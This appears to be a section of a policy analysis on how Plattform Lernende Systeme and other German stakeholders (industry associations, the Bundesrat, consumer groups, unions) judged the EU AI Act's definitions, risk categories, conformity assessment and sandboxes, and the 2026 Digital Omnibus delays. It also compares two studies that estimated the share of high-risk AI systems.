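Medicine was the first field in which members of Plattform Lernende Systeme described the AI Act as a burden on top of existing rules. Abtin Rad of the testing organisation TÜV SÜD discussed the law in the platform's interview *Safe AI in medicine* while the trilogue was still under way. He expected it to bring legal certainty and a harmonised market, but also more work for manufacturers, contradictions with medical device law and partly redundant requirements. He objected that testing bodies that had certified AI-based devices for years would need a new designation. He saw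 the shortage of AI experts among manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies as the biggest problem. TÜV SÜD has an interest here, since it earns money from third-party testing and would need the new designation itself.

The final law partly answers his objection. A body that already tests medical devices can also assess their AI if the authorities have checked its independence and expertise against certain requirements of the AI Act. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI-Verordnung* (September 2025), Klemens Budde, Karsten Hiltawsky and other members of the health working group say they want this check to be as simple as possible and doubt that every existing body will take on the extra work. Five of the fourteen members who wrote the paper work for companies in the industry, including Siemens Healthineers and Dräger.

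Their concern rests on experience with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Redesignating some testing bodies took almost two years. According to an industry survey, the average certification time rose from about six months to between 13 and 18. Another survey found that certification costs had increased by 124 per cent. These figures show how a shortage of qualified testers can delay a whole industry, and 93 per cent of German medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. They do not predict the cost of the AI Act, because they concern a different law and come from the companies that bear the costs.

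The paper calls for common definitions, a single set of technical documents for both laws and greater use of sandboxes, but not for an exemption for medical devices. It also questions whether human oversight always makes a system safer, because people rarely overrule automated decisions and may sometimes distrust a correct one. It therefore argues that the oversight duty should depend on the system.

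They find the AI Act more permissive than the older Medical Device Regulation on changes to certified systems. The Regulation requires a new certificate after a substantial change, and by 2023 no continuously learning device had reached the EU market under it. The AI Act has kept the Commission's exception for further learning that the provider planned in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has worked out a similar idea in draft guidance. The maker of an app that estimates the risk of sleep apnoea could plan changes to reduce false alarms, but would need a new approval to add another type of input data. This is more specific than the 2020 certification paper, which did not define which changes a certificate could cover.

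### Guide or obstacle?

The progress report that Plattform Lernende Systeme published in 2025 includes a joint interview on whether the AI Act guides or hinders competitiveness. Corina Apachiţe, head of AI at the car supplier Aumovio, sees both effects. Companies that comply early gain customers' trust and access to the European market, and carmakers and their suppliers already have experience with safety standards. But the additional documentation could make products more expensive. Fitting AI into the industry's established processes could also slow innovation so much that a product is out of date by the time production starts.

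Part of that second risk comes from the car industry's long development cycles rather than from the AI Act. Apachiţe says the demands on companies rise considerably in automated driving and intelligent traffic control. The high-risk rules apply directly to AI used as a safety component in road traffic management. For cars, the EU must first write comparable requirements into vehicle approval law, so the effect on automated driving is less immediate than her answer suggests.

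Janal is more favourable. She points out that the rules also bind American and Chinese developers who sell in the EU, and that a single regulation prevents member states from passing different rules. She also defends defining high-risk systems by area of use, because this does not depend on any particular technology. She concedes that the choice of areas is debatable, but notes that the Commission can add new uses, though only within the existing areas.

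Her own doubts are about how the law will work in practice. Developers must train high-risk systems on representative data, but data protection law sometimes prevents this. International technology companies have often ignored EU rules on data protection and competition, so she calls for effective enforcement and a stronger European AI industry.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its reasons, in a document published by the Council of the European Union, included delays in naming national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and the lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems. PLS authors had described much the same shortage in 2020, and the brochure did so again in 2024. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, with these new dates:

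| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation for each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The delay gives companies and testing bodies more time, but people affected by a hiring or credit-scoring system will wait 16 months longer for the law's protection. Help for small firms will also come later, although the new deadline for sandboxes still falls before those for high-risk systems.

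PLS does not appear to have commented on the Omnibus. Its interview series *3 Questions for* includes a conversation with Uta Wilkens on the duty to train staff in the use of AI, which has applied since February 2025. As of November 2026, none of the interview introductions mentioned the new deadlines. The 2025 paper on medical devices had urged lawmakers to align the two laws before the requirements for high-risk products were due to take effect in August 2027. Lawmakers now have an extra year to do so.

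## How other German stakeholders judged the same rules, 2021 to 2026

By the time the PLS white paper appeared in November 2021, many other German organisations had commented on the Commission's proposal. Almost all supported regulating AI by risk, but they disagreed about how many systems the law should cover and who should test them.

Most of these organisations openly represent particular interests. ZVEI speaks for the electrical and electronics industry, DIHK for the chambers of industry and commerce, and KI Bundesverband (the German AI Association) for AI companies. The consumer federation vzbv, for which Krafft and Zweig had written their 2019 report, supported stricter rules, as did the trade union confederation DGB and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, tried to accommodate both sides.

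### The definition of AI

The Commission's draft defined AI as software that uses certain techniques to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output for goals set by people. The techniques included machine learning, but also logic- and knowledge-based methods, statistics, search and optimisation. The PLS white paper had covered only systems that learn from data, and the business associations also wanted a narrower definition.

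ZVEI (2021) objected that the draft would cover software that schedules hospital appointments and the programmable controllers used in machine safety. The chambers of commerce were less hostile, conceding in DIHK's *Zu dem Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für ein Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that broad regulation could strengthen trust in the technology. But they wanted the definition to take account of how independently a system decides and whether it keeps learning at the customer's site.

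The Bundesrat (2021) praised the broad definition of AI but also asked for a much narrower one. It considered the breadth harmless in principle, since classifying a system as AI does not in itself create duties. But it warned that calculating an average might count as AI, and it wanted to restrict the law to systems that learn by themselves.

KI Bundesverband commented jointly with six associations from other countries in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They also call the definition of AI too broad, but they want the prohibitions and duties to cover other technology with an equivalent effect, because companies could otherwise build a banned system with a technique that the law does not mention. The warning is sensible, since a hiring program made of hand-written rules can discriminate too.

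The unions preferred the Commission's approach. In his *Stellungnahme zur EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), Suchy of the DGB told the Bundestag that the definition should stay as open to different technologies as possible. Article 3 of the final law requires that a system infer from its input how to produce its output, and the law has no list of techniques. The Article 3 requirement excludes much of the simple software that had worried the associations.

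### The risk categories

Most other German stakeholders accepted a fixed list of high-risk areas and argued about how long it should be, whereas the PLS authors preferred to judge each system in context.

ZVEI agreed in principle with limiting the high-risk class in this way. Its main objection was that the draft's "safety components" of products included parts whose failure endangers property as well as people. ZVEI wanted to delete the reference to property, because otherwise even simple software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance could be high-risk.

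DIHK's position was closer to that of PLS. It wanted the classification to depend on the concrete risk from a system's intended use, including its autonomy, and not to presume that whole areas such as education or human resources were risky. But it also asked for clear and narrow criteria so that companies could foresee additions to the list.

The Bundesrat asked for the list of high-risk AI systems to be narrowed in some respects and extended in others. It feared that small search or sorting algorithms would count as high-risk, and suggested calling the class "regulated AI" because the existing name might scare off users. It wanted to add systems that score people for access to health insurance, health care or housing. It also wanted the Commission to consider serious economic harm to large numbers of consumers when extending the list.

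In its first reaction, the consumer federation vzbv complained that the draft protected consumers only "very selectively". It then published a 28-page position paper, *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021), and a German summary, *KI-Regeln für Fairness und Verbrauchervertrauen* (2021). The summary calls the draft's scope too narrow and identifies the opacity of AI systems, and the hidden discrimination that results from it, as a central problem.

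The DGB welcomed work and education as high-risk areas but criticised the draft for covering only certain uses at work, such as hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. Two years later it opposed Parliament's proposal that a system's area of use should no longer be enough to make it high-risk, which would have moved the law towards case-by-case assessment. The DGB's *KI Verordnung der EU Kurzbewertung der Position des Europaeischen Parlaments* (2023) warns that this would make classification considerably harder and that many workplace systems would escape the planned impact assessment. A fixed list benefits employees because a provider cannot argue that its product falls outside the high-risk class.

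Like PLS, AlgorithmWatch argued that an AI system's risk depends partly on its context of use, but it wanted stricter rules. In November 2021 it signed a joint statement by more than a hundred civil-society organisations, reproduced in a post on the Chinese developer site CSDN. The signatories objected to sorting systems into risk levels in advance, because nobody can fully know the context of use beforehand. They called for more bans, fewer exemptions, public participation and legal remedies.

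### Conformity assessment

In 2020 PLS authors had proposed compulsory outside certification for the more critical systems. ZVEI welcomed that the Commission mostly let providers in the Annex III areas assess their own systems. It feared double certification when a manufacturer builds CE-marked AI software into another product, and wanted existing test results to remain valid along the supply chain. It also thought that companies with a suitable quality management system did not need a separate one for AI.

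ZVEI also wanted to cut back the duty to monitor systems after sale, which conflicts with the PLS authors' emphasis on ex post measures. It argued that a supplier often has no access to data from the finished product, or may not be allowed to use them. This is an obstacle to the automatic malfunction reports that Detlef Houdeau suggested in the white paper.

DIHK was mainly concerned about delays. It asked for enough capacity at the testing bodies and did not want companies to have to repeat the assessment every time they developed a product further.

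The Bundesrat's position was closest to the PLS certification paper. It argued that outside testing better guarantees independence and should be the rule where serious harm or violations of fundamental rights are possible, and it asked for such testing to be extended, especially to commercial high-risk systems. But it warned of a bottleneck, because the shortage of notified bodies for medical devices had already hurt companies and patients. In July 2023, the consumer federation vzbv also called for stronger independent risk assessment, according to Euro Security's *vzbv wants to protect consumers with AI regulation* (2023). Lawmakers nevertheless kept self-assessment for most of Annex III.

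### Sandboxes and innovation

Sandboxes were the least controversial part of the proposal. PLS presents them as protected test spaces that mainly help small firms, and the business associations and the Bundesrat agreed. DIHK wanted easy access with little paperwork. It also wanted tests of how people interact with the systems. ZVEI asked for a clear legal basis with clauses allowing case-by-case exceptions. The Bundesrat pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether companies in a sandbox could reuse personal data collected for another purpose, or who would be responsible for those data.

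KI Bundesverband and its partners went much further. The European AI Forum paper proposes that start-ups create their own sandboxes under a code of conduct, without having to involve an authority. They would have to comply fully with the law only after finding a market for their product. This would remove the supervision that justifies special treatment. The same paper calls for a ban on biometric surveillance with no exceptions for serious crimes, so its signatories did not want lighter rules in every area.

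The business associations and the Bundesrat shared the PLS steering committee's worry about how over-regulation would affect innovation. In a DIHK survey, about 11 per cent of companies used AI and another 27 per cent planned to within three years. About a third of companies with more than 1,000 employees used it, but only one in ten of those with fewer than ten. The Bundesrat cited a study by the Commission and the European Investment Bank that put European AI start-ups and small firms 4 to 8 billion euros a year behind those in the United States and China in investment.

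These figures show that Europe and its small firms were behind before the AI Act existed, but not how much the law would slow them down.

Consumer and union representatives argued that innovation also depends on trust. The vzbv said the proposed rules would not increase trust. The DGB argued in *The German Trade Union Confederation's Position on the EU Commission's draft* (2021) that AI could significantly improve working conditions, but only if employees can understand, assess and control the systems and have a say in their use.

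### Two attempts to apply the categories

Much of this argument was about how many systems would be high-risk, and in 2021 nobody had good numbers. Two groups later tried to find out by classifying real systems, mainly under the Commission's original draft.

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) used a list of German AI products and projects that PLS maintains on its website. Two of the study's four authors, Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, had also co-written the PLS white paper. The research ministry, which founded PLS, paid for part of the study. In 2020, two of the four authors had argued for regulation before a Bundestag commission and were told that any rules would go too far, which prompted them to look for numbers.

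They started with 760 entries from 2019 and removed duplicates, entries without a product and entries whose descriptions were too vague. Two computer scientists and a lawyer then classified the rest independently, in batches of 50, and discussed their disagreements after each batch. When several classes applied to an entry, they chose the strictest.

The second study, appliedAI's *Empfehlungen für innovationsfreundliche Klassifizierungsregeln in der KI-Verordnung* (2023), covers 106 systems from appliedAI's own public library, used in company functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. The reviewers asked whether each system was AI under the law, whether the law applied to it, whether it was banned and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They also considered amendments proposed in 2022.

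appliedAI is a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI. It offers them services and was developing a risk classification tool and other aids for complying with the AI Act, so it could benefit if companies found the rules confusing. Its partner companies helped to develop the classification method, and the Bavarian digital ministry co-published the results. Andreas Liebl, one of the two authors, has an advisory role in PLS.

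| | Hauer and colleagues | appliedAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a clear class | 514 | 64 |
| Banned | 0 | 1, possibly |
| High-risk | 160 (31%) | 19 (18%) |
| Transparency duties only | 39 (8%) | Not counted separately |
| Low-risk | 315 (61%) | 44 (42%) |
| Unclear | 21, not included in the percentages | 42 (40%) |

appliedAI's summary gives slightly different percentages, but the table follows its detailed counts. If all its unclear cases turned out to be high-risk, the share would rise to 58 per cent. The Commission had expected between 5 and 15 per cent.

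The high-risk shares depend heavily on the samples. Of the 160 high-risk systems that Hauer and colleagues found, 98 were medical devices, which already needed outside testing. Another 18 belonged to vehicles, ships or aircraft, which the draft largely exempted from its direct requirements. Only 25 were high-risk because of Annex III, about 5 per cent of all the systems in the study. appliedAI left out specialised products such as medical devices but included ten systems for human resources, nine of which were high-risk. Only about 10 per cent of its other 96 systems were high-risk.

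The unclear shares differ partly because the methods differed. Hauer and colleagues discarded another 70 systems during their discussions because the descriptions contained too little information. If these counted as unclear, their unclear share would be about 15 per cent instead of 4. appliedAI kept such cases and concedes that more detail might have resolved some of them.

Some of the cases it treated as clear also look doubtful. It classified a bank's anti-money-laundering software as high-risk under law enforcement, but later stated that it was unclear whether a bank carrying out such checks acts on behalf of an authority. It also counted a system that recognises callers by their voices as biometric identification, although the draft covered only remote identification.

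Neither sample represents German industry. The PLS list contains only systems that companies and researchers chose to enter, and few people would publicly register a system they expected to be banned. Some of appliedAI's systems were in use outside Europe. Both studies also predate the exemption for systems listed in the Act that pose no significant risk, so their percentages do not apply to the final law. Nor do the percentages measure compliance costs. Hauer and colleagues found no sign of over-regulation in their data but warned against relying on the exact figures.

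### What the studies mean for case-by-case assessment

The difficult cases support the PLS claim that context matters. Hauer and colleagues could not classify software that predicts when machines need maintenance, because its failure is dangerous only if no other safety check remains. A company might drop the other checks as it comes to trust the software. They also could not classify a program that searches chats for adults who try to groom children. It would probably be high-risk if a judicial authority used it, but the description did not name a user.

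appliedAI had similar trouble with the allocation of tasks at work. A route suggestion for a lorry driver may be harmless if the driver can ignore it, but not if ignoring it has consequences for the driver's job. This is close to the white paper's question of whether people can decide freely in practice.

The studies give less support to the white paper's remedy of assessing systems individually under broader criteria. Even with a list, the three reviewers in the first study agreed without discussion on only about 60 per cent of the systems, compared with 26 per cent expected by chance. At least one was unsure about more than a quarter of the systems. The computer scientists struggled with the references to other laws, and the lawyer with the technology. Individual assessment would require more information about each system and more judgement, so reviewers would probably agree less often.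 It would also be difficult for small firms without their own lawyers and engineers.

appliedAI therefore wanted clearer definitions, official guidelines with examples, and a central European office that gives quick and binding answers. That seems a more practical way to take context into account than assessing every system from scratch. Most systems in both samples would still need only a quick check, provided that their descriptions were good enough.

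### The trilogue

The German government entered the final negotiations supporting the Council's text of December 2022, though it still saw room for improvement (Bundesregierung, 2023). Answering questions from the Left party in the Bundestag in August 2023, it opposed classifying all generative AI as high-risk. It did not consider the underlying models high-risk either, because they have no specific purpose, but it had not yet decided what requirements would suit them.

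The government saw no reason to depart from the EU's usual system of conformity assessment and market surveillance, and noted that voluntary certification would remain possible. It did not take up the Bundesrat's request for more outside testing. But it supported rights for people affected by AI, which product safety law does not normally include. It had not yet reached a position on many other questions, such as emotion recognition.

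Business was divided over the December 2023 deal. Bitkom (2023), the digital industry association, rejected it as a showpiece for politicians at the expense of the economy and society. It objected mainly that the law would regulate general-purpose models as a technology, regardless of how people used them. It liked the planned codes of practice, in which companies help work out the details, but thought the law itself fixed too many requirements that would soon be out of date.

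The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) welcomed the agreement a day later. Its *EU AI Act* (2023) called the deal a decisive step towards legal certainty and in some respects milder than Parliament's position. The association doubted that the amount of computation used in training was a good measure of risk, a criticism that the PLS brochure also reported. It also warned that sandboxes would not be enough to help companies bring products to market, and criticised the lack of a commitment to European research funding.

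The two associations may have disagreed partly because their members differ. KI Bundesverband represents more than 400 small firms, start-ups and entrepreneurs, and many such companies build on models from larger developers. It wanted those developers to share information and bear a fair part of the regulatory burden, which would be difficult if the law applied only to finished applications.

The unions were more satisfied than they had been in 2021. In autumn 2023, DGB (2023) called the law an important basis for transparency and trust, especially at work. The DGB had long asked for a clause allowing member states to adopt their own rules on AI in the workplace, and it noted that the federal government had backed this in November 2022. The final law contains such a clause, so DGB (2024) gave a broadly positive verdict and called for a German law on AI at work. It also welcomed the more workable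 method of classifying high-risk systems, although it had opposed Parliament's version of such a change a year earlier.

### The Digital Omnibus

By 2026 the debate had moved on to how and when to apply the law. In March, the consumer federation vzbv commented on the German bill that sets up the authorities for the AI Act. Its statement was titled *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), or "Take consumers into account in AI supervision!"

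Companies were more concerned with relief from the rules. When the EU institutions agreed on the Digital Omnibus in May, Bitkom (2026) called the result a good signal for industrial AI. It welcomed the later deadlines for high-risk systems and expected the changes to spare companies duplicate tests and paperwork.

Bitkom also criticised the agreement for not going far enough. It wanted the new approach for machinery to cover medical devices and radio equipment as well, whereas the PLS health working group had not asked for an exemption for medical devices. Bitkom also wanted to give companies that use generative AI more time to meet the transparency duties, because the official guidance was due only shortly before the duties took effect.
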